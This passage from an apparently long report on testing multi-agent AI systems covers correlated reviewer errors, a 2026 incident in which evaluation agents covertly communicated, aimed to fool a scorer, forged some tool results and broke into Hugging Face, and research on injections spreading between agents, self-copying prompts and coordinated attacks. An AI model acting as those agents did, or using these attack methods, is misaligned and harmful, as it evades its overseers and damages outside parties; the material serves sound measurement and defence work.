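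0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ = 0.0501

About 50 faults in 1,000 therefore get past all three reviewers, rather than one in 1,000, although their individual test results haven't changed. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't reduce the joint miss rate below 5 per cent.

To measure this, a tester plants known faults, has every agent review them separately and records which agents miss each one. Dividing the joint miss rate by the rate expected from independent reviewers gives 0.0501 / 0.001, or about 50. The result can also be expressed as a number of independent reviewers:

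effective reviewers = log(joint miss rate) / log(individual miss rate)

In this example, log(0.0501) / log(0.1) = 1.3, so the three agents together catch about as many faults as 1.3 independent reviewers would. The formula is an illustration, not a standard measure, and it assumes that all reviewers have the same miss rate. The planted faults need to resemble real ones, because obvious faults would make the group look more diverse than it is.

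In studies using exam-style questions, models' errors overlap far more than they would by chance. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if each model had failed on 80 per cent of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three such cases (12,000 × 0.8³⁷). Some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, but a tester would still find that all the models disagreed with the key.

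Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent reviewers. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading every agent may reduce the number of mistakes but increase the share that agents have in common.

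How much shared errors matter depends on how the group combines its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

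No member of the group was correct on 1.6 per cent of questions, but the majority was wrong on 15.7 per cent. A joint miss rate measures the first problem and suits a review in which one objection is enough to stop a change. Such a review produces more false alarms. If three reviewers each independently object to 5 per cent of sound changes, at least one will object to 14 per cent of them. For a group that votes, the tester should measure the accuracy of the vote and compare it with that of the best single member.

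Agents can also end up sharing an error by communicating. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents estimating a probability criticised each other's views, and a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

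A tester can detect when discussion leads an agent to abandon a correct answer by recording each agent's answer before and after the discussion. Suppose that on 40 questions, exactly one of three agents starts with the right answer. If that agent abandons it on 18 of them, the group loses 45 per cent of its correct minority views. The tester should also count how often the agent with the right answer persuades the others, since final accuracy alone doesn't show whether the discussion corrected errors or spread them.

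### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker had told them to. The main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a separate investigation by researchers from the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

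The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But many shared a service that supplied software packages, and some found a way to leave messages in it.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. That evening, one agent, whose task was apparently impossible, set up what became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

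At first, the agents mainly asked each other for help. They soon began larger projects, in which dozens or hundreds of agents looked for a general way to cheat on the benchmark. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agreed to experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but could provide information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results. The agents also sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

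The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Agents found login details that users had accidentally exposed online and broke into the company's systems on 11 July. About 700 agents took part. Over the next two days they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and downloaded private data and code.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert about other activity on the company's own systems, and they connected the two events the next day. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation and announced its involvement on 21 July.

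### Explanations and disputes

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned goals. An internal research model trained for persistence and collaboration carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, according to Wijk and colleagues.

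The evidence linking impossible tasks to use of the board is fairly strong. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board, perhaps because they had more time to look for another approach after failing.

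OpenAI also found earlier signs of this behaviour in training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions, and a few had used improvised channels to exchange information. OpenAI thinks these agents generalised from training with an approved collaboration tool. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same while its more serious forms increased sharply, so a tester who counted only the total would have missed the change.

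The two reports differ about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) also lists solutions to specific tasks and access to shared computing resources among the agents' stated reasons, so the accounts may partly reflect different agents.

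The agents had found a way to produce the required answers within hours. They kept working because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

Accounts also differ on whether the agents recognised what they were doing. In transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. This contradicts an earlier report, published in July by Fortune (2026), that the models were not explicitly hacking and might not have considered their actions cheating. However, the agents' written reasoning may not fully reflect what caused their actions.

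The reports also describe the records differently. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 per cent. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Still, a measurement of a group's behaviour is unreliable if members of the group can change the records it is based on.

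Wijk and colleagues had limited access to the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the investigation to 7–13 July, although the researchers say that the agreed period began on 26 June and that nearly all their data came from the later dates. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed mistakes in its analysis but no deliberate deception, which they could not rule out.

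A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms. Wijk and colleagues praised the company for sharing its data and inviting outsiders early. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the dangerous activity. In preliminary tests after the incident, its standard product setup reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Wijk and colleagues think the usual cyber safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they did not test this.

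### Measurements of the group

A test of one isolated agent could not have produced a shared attack. Measuring participation, unsanctioned communication and time to detection across the whole group could have captured it.

| Measurement | Value in the incident |
|---|---|
| Share of board users that joined the attack | About 700 of 1,200 (58%) |
| Share of agents already on the board for at least four hours that joined | Over 90% of 533 |
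| Unsanctioned communication | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 58 per agent |
| Time from the main board's first message to the alert of 19 July | 11 days |
| Time from the break-in to that alert | 8 days |

The participation rate depends on which agents the tester counts. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were only 3.5 per cent of all agents in the evaluation, but over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board joined the attack.

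Counting unsanctioned messages would have given the earliest warning. These agents were supposed to be isolated, so the expected number of messages between them was zero, but the main board was busy more than two days before the attack. In a system whose agents are allowed to communicate, the tester would instead need to count messages outside the approved channels or about forbidden activities.

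Detecting the agents' behaviour did not stop it. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A useful test therefore also records the time from detection to containment, which was more than three weeks for the June alert.

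Researchers could test for joint action in a sealed environment by giving agents some impossible tasks and a shared resource, then comparing connected groups with the same number of isolated agents. Suppose an isolated agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of runs. Among ten isolated agents, at least one will break it 9.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If connected groups of ten break it in 30 per cent of runs, the connection adds about 20 percentage points. The test should also vary the agents' reasoning budgets, since at OpenAI more reasoning was associated with more use of the board.

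This rate can't be estimated from the incident alone. The 700 participants are not 700 independent cases, because they read the same messages and joined the same attack. The reports also omit how many comparable evaluations ended without an attack. METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those records would also need to include evaluations without misbehaviour before anyone could use them to estimate how often groups of agents do this.

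## How an attack spreads from one agent to others

When an attacker takes over one agent in a group, that agent's messages can carry the attack to the rest. The attacker then only has to reach the agent that reads outside text, even if a different agent holds the permissions the attacker needs.

### One injection's path through a group

Suppose an outsider emails the group of four agents that prepares the weekly sales report, and the email contains an instruction to attach the customer list and send a copy to an outside address.

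The attack begins when the mail worker opens the email. If the worker accepts the instruction, it may record it in shared memory as a user requirement. The database worker reads the memory and fetches the list. The orchestrator then finds the list and a note about an extra recipient in the draft, and sends the draft. The mail worker could neither read the database nor send anything, and the orchestrator never saw the original email.

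The attack can fail at each step. Suppose a tester runs it 100 times and the mail worker opens the email every time. The mail worker passes the instruction on in 40 runs, the database worker complies in 20 of those, and the orchestrator sends the list in 12 of those. The attack succeeds in 12 per cent of runs (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60).

If the tester had tested each agent separately, by planting the same email in its mail and checking for a leaked customer list, every agent would have passed, because the mail worker has no access to the list and the other agents never read outside mail.

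Permissions can also shift within a group. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes "unsafe delegation escalation", in which an agent gains powers its designer didn't intend. For example, an agent that should only check results may inherit permissions from the agents it works with and start carrying out tasks. An attacker who reaches that agent then needs fewer steps.

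### Why agents act on one another's messages

Agents have to act on one another's messages to divide the work. A database worker that refused its orchestrator's requests would be useless. But requests arrive as ordinary text, and the receiving agent usually cannot verify from that text who wrote it or whether the sender is still working for the user. The sender may also have reworded the attacker's instruction, removing signs that a detector might have caught.

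*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it, even without an injection or a jailbreak. This is 100 per cent of models, not of attempts, and newer models may behave differently. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) finds that models rely too heavily on other agents' opinions, even when these contradict the models' own knowledge, and make little use of each agent's past reliability.

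After the Hugging Face incident, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would continue another agent's unsafe plan in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. In each of 20 scenarios, the researchers gave an agent half-finished work that was leading to a forbidden action and told it to continue. Across four model setups, agents did harm in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 per cent of tasks with inherited work. The rates with inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful action directly.

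A model that rarely starts an unsafe plan may therefore still join one. But Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe work and inserted it directly into the agent's history, so they did not measure how often agents produce such plans or pass them on on their own initiative.

### Tampering with messages

An attacker might be able to alter messages without controlling any agent, for example if the agents run on different servers and communicate over a network. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attacking model that intercepted the messages to one agent and adjusted its instructions to that agent during the conversation. The attacking model had information about the group's task but not about how the group was organised.

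The researchers tested four structures. In a chain, each of three agents passes its work to the next. In a tree, two pairs of lower-level agents report to two higher-level ones. In a complete group, all three agents can talk to one another, and in a random group the connections among four agents change with each task. The attacker tried either to change the group's output in a specified way or to make the group refuse to answer. These are the shares of tasks on which it succeeded with GPT-4o agents in AutoGen, a multi-agent framework:

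| Structure | Changed the answer to a biology question | Added an unwanted function to a program | Made the group refuse a biology question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

He et al. suggest that discussion between agents helps when the manipulation produces something easy to notice, such as a wrong answer. An extra function doesn't stop a program from working, so other agents have less reason to object to it.

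The protection also depended on which agent the attacker chose, so a tester who tries only one position can badly underestimate the danger. In the complete group, the success rate for changed answers rose from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent when the attacker targeted the third agent to speak instead of the second. That is slightly higher than the chain's rate, so open discussion gave no advantage when the attacker could influence the last speaker. In the tree, targeting a higher-level agent instead of a lower-level one raised the rate from 40.7 to 67.4 per cent.

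The same attack worked against MetaGPT, a framework that organises agents in a chain, on at least 75 per cent of programming tasks, whichever agent it targeted. Against ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents acting as chief executive or chief product officer, but did on 45 to 69 per cent of tasks through the chief technology officer or the programmer. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which limits what the agents in the early phases can pass on. The chief technology officer and the programmer help write the code, so the attacker could reach the product through them.

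These success rates don't carry over to newer models. *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to its own tests, and the method failed in every case on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-replicating prompt is an injection that also makes each agent copy the injection into its output, so the next agent receives the full attack. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested such prompts on groups in which the first agent read an email, PDF or web page and the others refined the result. It combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack, for 360 cases, and tested data theft separately.

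When all the agents could see the full message history, copying the malicious prompt between agents raised the success rate of most attacks by 14 per cent with GPT-4o and 209 per cent with GPT-3.5. Data theft was an exception, as it worked better without copying in larger groups, probably because each agent already had a complicated task and copying the prompt made that task harder.

Self-replication made more difference to an attack's success when each agent saw only part of the history. With this restriction, self-replicating prompts succeeded about 20 per cent less often than with the full history, but prompts that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent.

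Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent compromised at the start. On average, all agents were compromised after 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and after about 11 turns in the town of 50. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of compromised agents can at most double each turn, so the fastest possible times are four and six turns.

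This spread depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent recalled only three at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that the model assigned. When the prompt manipulated this score, the attack spread to every agent. Without the manipulation, the number of compromised agents soon fell to zero because the agents stopped recalling the prompt.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) shows that an attack can spread even when agents never exchange messages. Each simulated person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants are connected only by the documents their users share. An assistant that reads a poisoned document may store the attacker's instruction and later reproduce it in a new document, which someone else's assistant then reads. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of agents in the larger simulations, through chains of up to eight handovers.

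In the main experiments, assistants could send documents to an outside service run by the attacker, which restored a clean copy of the attack instruction each time. Without this service, the instruction degraded as assistants summarised it or left parts out. Strict limits on outside connections would therefore prevent the strongest version of the attack. The researchers also developed a separate prompt for each model, so the results apply to an attacker who has been able to practise on the target model.

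### Microsoft's tests of agent networks

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and could post in a forum, send direct messages, transfer money and trade goods. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and had built up weeks of conversation history before the tests.

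In one test, a single message asked an agent to disclose private data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed its user's data. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used over 100 model calls, which the agents' users would have had to pay for.

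In another test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation about a second agent and encouraged a few others to support it. The post received 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented evidence of their own. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

The attacker also created three accounts that contacted the same agent about a made-up audit and named one another as people who could confirm it. Many agents accepted this confirmation and disclosed information about their private conversations. A few refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential." Asking others for confirmation makes an agent safer only if they are independent of the person making the claim.

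An attacker's involvement can become invisible once one agent passes the attack on. In another test, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and within five messages it had obtained and passed on details of the disability and medical schedule of the second agent's user. The second agent never received any text from the attacker, so a filter checking its messages for known injections would have found nothing.

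These case studies don't measure how often such attacks succeed. Microsoft Research selected striking examples from one platform, and six agents in one test group are too few to estimate a rate. But the examples do show failures that would not appear in a test of one agent.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws on a year of red teaming of deployed systems. The most consistently exploited failure was bypassing human approval. People approved requests out of fatigue, or the agent reached a harmful result through small steps that didn't individually seem to need review. Indirect injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, and they often occurred together because one successful injection could leave an instruction in the agent's memory for later sessions.

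The taxonomy adds seven failure modes, including "inter-agent trust escalation", in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it doesn't have and the orchestrator doesn't check. Microsoft gives no counts for any of the failures and doesn't list this one among its most common findings, so how often it happens in deployed systems is unclear. The company recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically and that orchestrators never grant extra permissions based on an agent's claimed role.

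### Measuring the spread

In the sales-report example, an attack succeeded in 12 of 100 runs. Five measurements together give a fuller account of such a test:

| Measurement | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| System-level attack success | Share of runs in which the group carries out the attacker's goal, whichever agents take part | 12% |
| Share of agents compromised | Compromised agents divided by all agents, averaged over runs | 18% |
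| Steps until containment | Handovers between the first compromised agent and the last, in runs where the attack stops | 0 in 20 runs, 1 in 8 runs |
| Highest permission reached | The most powerful permission that a compromised agent uses for the attacker | Outside email in 12 runs, the customer database in 8, shared memory in 20, none in 60 |
| Task success by number compromised | Share of user tasks the group completes safely with 0, 1, 2 or more compromised agents | A separate test |

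The 18 per cent is 72 compromised agents (40 mail workers, 20 database workers and 12 orchestrators) out of the 400 in 100 runs. If the tester counts only the 40 runs in which the attack got started, the share is 45 per cent (72 / 160). The tester also has to decide which agents count as compromised. An agent that quotes a planted instruction as a warning has passed on the text but isn't working for the attacker.

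The 12 successful attacks have no containment time because the group never stopped them. The tester should report them separately, as well as any runs that end at a step limit. Microsoft Research's message circulated for 12 minutes before a platform limit stopped it, so recording those 12 minutes as containment time would wrongly credit the agents.

Permissions have no natural units, so an average of them would mean little. A count of compromised agents at each permission level is more useful to an owner, because an attack that compromises three agents with access to public documents may do less harm than one that reaches only the agent in charge of payments.

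For the last measurement, the tester compromises a fixed number of agents directly instead of waiting for an attack to spread. Suppose the group completes 80 per cent of tasks safely with no compromised agents, 72 per cent with one, 48 per cent with two and 20 per cent with three. Dividing the last three figures by the first gives robustness ratios of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.25. The large drop between one and two compromised agents suggests that the group can usually correct one bad member but not two. As in tests with one faulty member, the tester should also report the ratio for the choice of agents that lowers it most.

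### The spreading number

In large networks, a useful further measure is the spreading number, the expected number of agents that each compromised agent will compromise in turn. Epidemiologists use the same idea for diseases. In the simplest model, it is:

spreading number = contacts × probability of transmission

If each compromised agent contacts four others and each contact has a 20 per cent chance of compromising the recipient, the spreading number is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. On average, the first agent compromises 0.8 others, those compromise 0.64 more, and so on. The attack tends to die out after compromising an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

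At 30 per cent, the spreading number is 1.2, so the attack can grow. In the tenth round of transmission, each starting agent leads to an average of about six newly compromised agents (1.2¹⁰). But there is a 24 per cent chance that none of the first agent's four contacts accepts the attack (0.7⁴), and about a 60 per cent chance that the attack eventually dies out. One failed outbreak is therefore weak evidence that a network is below the threshold.

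These calculations assume that every agent has the same number of contacts and the same chance of accepting the attack, that the outcomes are independent, and that each contact is with an agent not yet exposed to the attack. They also assume that each compromised agent gets only one round of contacts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses this model for groups of financial trading agents and notes that it describes only the early phase of an attack. Later, the attack runs out of new agents to reach, as it did in Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns.

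The number of contacts can matter as much as the models' resistance. Making agents ten times as resistant does not change the spreading number if they also have ten times as many contacts. In a forum where everyone reads every post, each agent in a group of 100 has 99 contacts, so a transmission rate just above 1 per cent is enough for an attack to grow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* estimates that even the most resistant model it considered would exceed the threshold for growth in a forum with more than ten agents.

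An attack also spreads further when agents stay compromised for longer. If a compromised agent contacts four new agents in every round and the transmission rate is 20 per cent, the spreading number is 0.8 if the agent stays compromised for one round and 4 if it stays compromised for five. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this effect, assuming five contacts per round and a 5 per cent chance that a compromised agent recovers in each round. It measures transmission rates of 40 to 84 per cent, depending on the model. Even with the most resistant model, about 95 per cent of agents end up compromised. This result depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate, and a system that cleared its agents' memories after each task could do much better.

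A small group can also be at risk when the spreading number is low. Microsoft Research's circulating message went from each agent to only one other, so its spreading number could not exceed 1, yet it reached all six agents. In the sales-report group, an attack needs only two handovers to reach the agent that can send mail.

### Coordinated attacks and the Shapley value

An attacker may also compromise several agents at the start and make their messages support one another. Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated groups of agents for banking, software engineering and customer relations. Each group had an orchestrator, coordinators and specialists, and several agents had to approve a sensitive action. The attacker knew every agent's role and could see their messages, but could compromise only two agents and not the one that would carry out the action. These are the shares of malicious tasks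 in which the group carried out the forbidden action:

| Model | Most successful earlier method | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 61.8% |

The researchers refined the coordinated attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other two models, so Claude's higher rate may reflect the extra attempts rather than a weaker model. The attacks succeeded much less often in customer relations than in software engineering. But the groups also failed at many ordinary customer-relations tasks, so some of those attacks may have failed because the agents lacked the ability to carry them out.

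In one successful attack, the forbidden action was a password reset requested from an unfamiliar device. The two compromised agents, which were responsible for checking the customer's identity and the device, both reported no problems. A third, uncompromised agent flagged the activity as risky, but the group reset the password anyway.

To choose which agents to compromise, Xu and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. In this case, the result is the attack success rate. The method takes every possible order in which the attacker could compromise the agents, records how much each agent adds to the success rate when its turn comes, and averages:

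Shapley value of agent i = average over all orders of [v(earlier agents and i) − v(earlier agents)]

Here v is the attack success rate when the attacker has compromised the agents in brackets. Suppose the rate is zero with no compromised agents, 10 per cent with only A or only B compromised, and 60 per cent with both. If A is compromised first, it adds 10 points and B adds the other 50. If B is compromised first, the contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each agent (10 + 50) / 2 = 30 points, and the two values add up to 60.

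Agents can have equal Shapley values in two systems that have different weaknesses. If the success rate were 30 per cent with A or B alone and 60 per cent with both, each agent would again get 30 points. Protecting one of them would then reduce the success rate to 30 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the first case. The interaction index measures this difference. For two agents, it is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(no agents), which is 40 points in the first case and zero in the second.

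Xu and colleagues found that a few agents accounted for most of the vulnerability, and that which agents these were depended on the task. An agent that retrieved transactions mattered a lot in payment tasks but little in others. Two agents with high individual values didn't always make an effective pair.

The method requires many tests because the number of possible sets of agents doubles with each agent added. For the banking group, which had six agents that the attacker could compromise, the researchers tested all 64 sets. For the larger groups, they tested a sample. They replaced the chosen agents' outputs directly, so the values measure how much damage an agent can do once compromised, not how easily an attacker could compromise it. An owner deciding which agents to protect first needs to know both. A high value doesn't mean the agent is at fault, since it may just have an important job.

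Testing each agent separately can't reveal this kind of interaction. If attacks succeeded 10 per cent of the time against each of two agents, an owner who assumed the agents failed independently would expect at least one to fail about 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²), far below the 60 per cent in the example.

### When extra agents help

An extra agent can spread an attack or stop it. Suppose each compromised agent has four contacts and a 30 per cent transmission rate, so that it compromises 1.2 others on average. This average is the spreading number. Adding a fifth contact that behaves like the others raises the spreading number to 1.5. If the designer instead adds an agent that checks every message and independently stops 80 per cent of the attacks that would have worked, the transmission rate falls to 6 per cent and the spreading number to 0.24.

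The benefit shrinks if the checker has the same weaknesses as the other agents, just as reviewers built on similar models often make the same errors. Suppose the checker misses 20 per cent of injections, and all of these are among the 30 per cent that the recipients would accept. The transmission rate is then 20 per cent and the spreading number 0.8, although the checker scores the same on its own test. As with the code reviewers, testers need to measure how often the checker and the agents it protects fail on the same injection.

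Checks work best against attackers who can't coordinate. In Xu and colleagues' tests, earlier attack methods sometimes did worse when they compromised more agents, because those agents' messages contradicted one another and the rest of the group noticed. Coordinated attacks removed these contradictions and kept improving as the number of compromised agents grew. Even a checker that hasn't been compromised may have no effect if the group can ignore it, as in the password reset. A checker that could block actions would have prevented that attack, but it would also have blocked some legitimate resets.

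How agents handle messages also affects how well checks work. Lee and Tiwari labelled messages from other agents so that recipients could tell them apart from the user's instructions. The labels did little alone but greatly reduced the spread of attacks when combined with other defences. Filtering or rewording messages may also stop an attack, but Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warn that it can remove details the receiving agent needs.

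Agents can sometimes also pass on caution. On Microsoft Research's platform, one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later used its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. The study had no comparison group without the post, so it can't show how many of those refusals the post caused.

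## How certain the scores are and how to report them together

### Sampling error

If a tester makes 300 attacks on an agent and all of them fail, some attacks may still work. When the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that would still give this result 5 per cent of the time is the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence:

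upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failed attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks such an agent might face, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 2.3 per cent. Saban's bound of 2.6 per cent for 140 failed attacks matches a stricter convention that uses 0.025 instead of 0.05.

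Small samples also make it hard to compare agents. If six of 300 attacks succeed, the observed rate is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. This is a Wilson interval, which works better for rates near zero than the usual margin-of-error formula. A tester needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1 and 2 per cent.

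Attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 when every attempt on a scenario has the same result. Suppose the 300 attempts were made up of ten on each of 30 scenarios. If ρ is 0.5, they give about as much information as 55 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 5.3 per cent. If ρ is 1, they give only as much as 30 independent attempts, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

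The bound of 1 per cent still holds for the average rate across those 30 scenarios. The higher bounds apply when the tester wants to generalise to other scenarios of the same kind, which is usually the purpose of a test. Adding scenarios then helps much more than adding attempts. With ρ at 0.5, doubling the attempts per scenario raises the effective number from 55 to 57, while doubling the number of scenarios raises it to 109. When every attack fails, the tester can't estimate ρ from the results and has to take it from a similar test or assume the worst case.

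The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark beat Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. The 100 attempts therefore succeeded about as often as 21 independent ones would have (log 0.37 / log 0.953).

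Testers can also calculate intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws scenarios at random from the test, allowing repeats, keeps all the attempts on each one, and recalculates the success rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. This method needs at least some successes, because if every attack failed, every redrawn sample contains only failures and the interval runs from zero to zero.

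### Judge error

Confidence intervals assume that the tester knows which attacks succeeded. Suppose attacks succeed in 1 per cent of 10,000 runs, and the judge catches 90 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe runs. The judge then finds 90 of the 100 real successes, but also flags 99 of the 9,900 safe runs. The reported rate is 1.9 per cent, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the reported successes are false.

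If the tester knows both error rates, a formula can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01, or 1 per cent. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent would raise the corrected rate to 1.6 per cent, and assuming 1.5 per cent would lower it to 0.4 per cent. Measuring a 1 per cent false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs that people have confirmed as safe.

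Judge errors also make agents look more alike than they are. With the same judge, an agent that attackers beat in 0.1 per cent of runs would get a reported rate of 1.1 per cent, and an agent they beat ten times as often would get 1.9 per cent.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags about 1 per cent of attempts and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 attempts on a perfectly secure agent. A tester who counts scenarios with at least one success therefore has to confirm the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did by hand for their adaptive attacks.

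Checking the 189 flagged runs would remove the false alarms, but it would not find the ten missed successes, which are among the 9,811 unflagged runs. A random sample of 300 unflagged runs would include none of the ten about 74 per cent of the time. It takes less work to estimate the detection rate by giving the judge transcripts of attacks known to have worked, as long as these are as hard to recognise as those in the test.

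A judge's overall agreement with human reviewers isn't enough to calculate how often it mislabels safe runs or how often it mislabels hijacked ones. The GPT-5 judge in StakeBench, the shopping test, agreed with people about 90 per cent of the time, which is adequate when attacks succeed in around half of runs. But a judge that mislabelled 10 per cent of both safe and hijacked runs would report a true attack success rate of 1 per cent as 11 per cent.

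In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) argues that a single judge model can hide disagreement and uncertainty behind one score. His open-source tool uses several "jurors", models instructed to assess the same transcript from different perspectives. When they disagree, the tool can have them vote again. Its report links each judgement to the turns that support it. Bousetouane works for the company behind the tool, so an independent comparison with other judges would be stronger evidence.

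A majority vote of three judges with independent errors would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.03 per cent, but the benefit shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes. Either way, the links to particular turns let a person check a disputed result without reading the whole transcript.

### How instructions affect what red teams find

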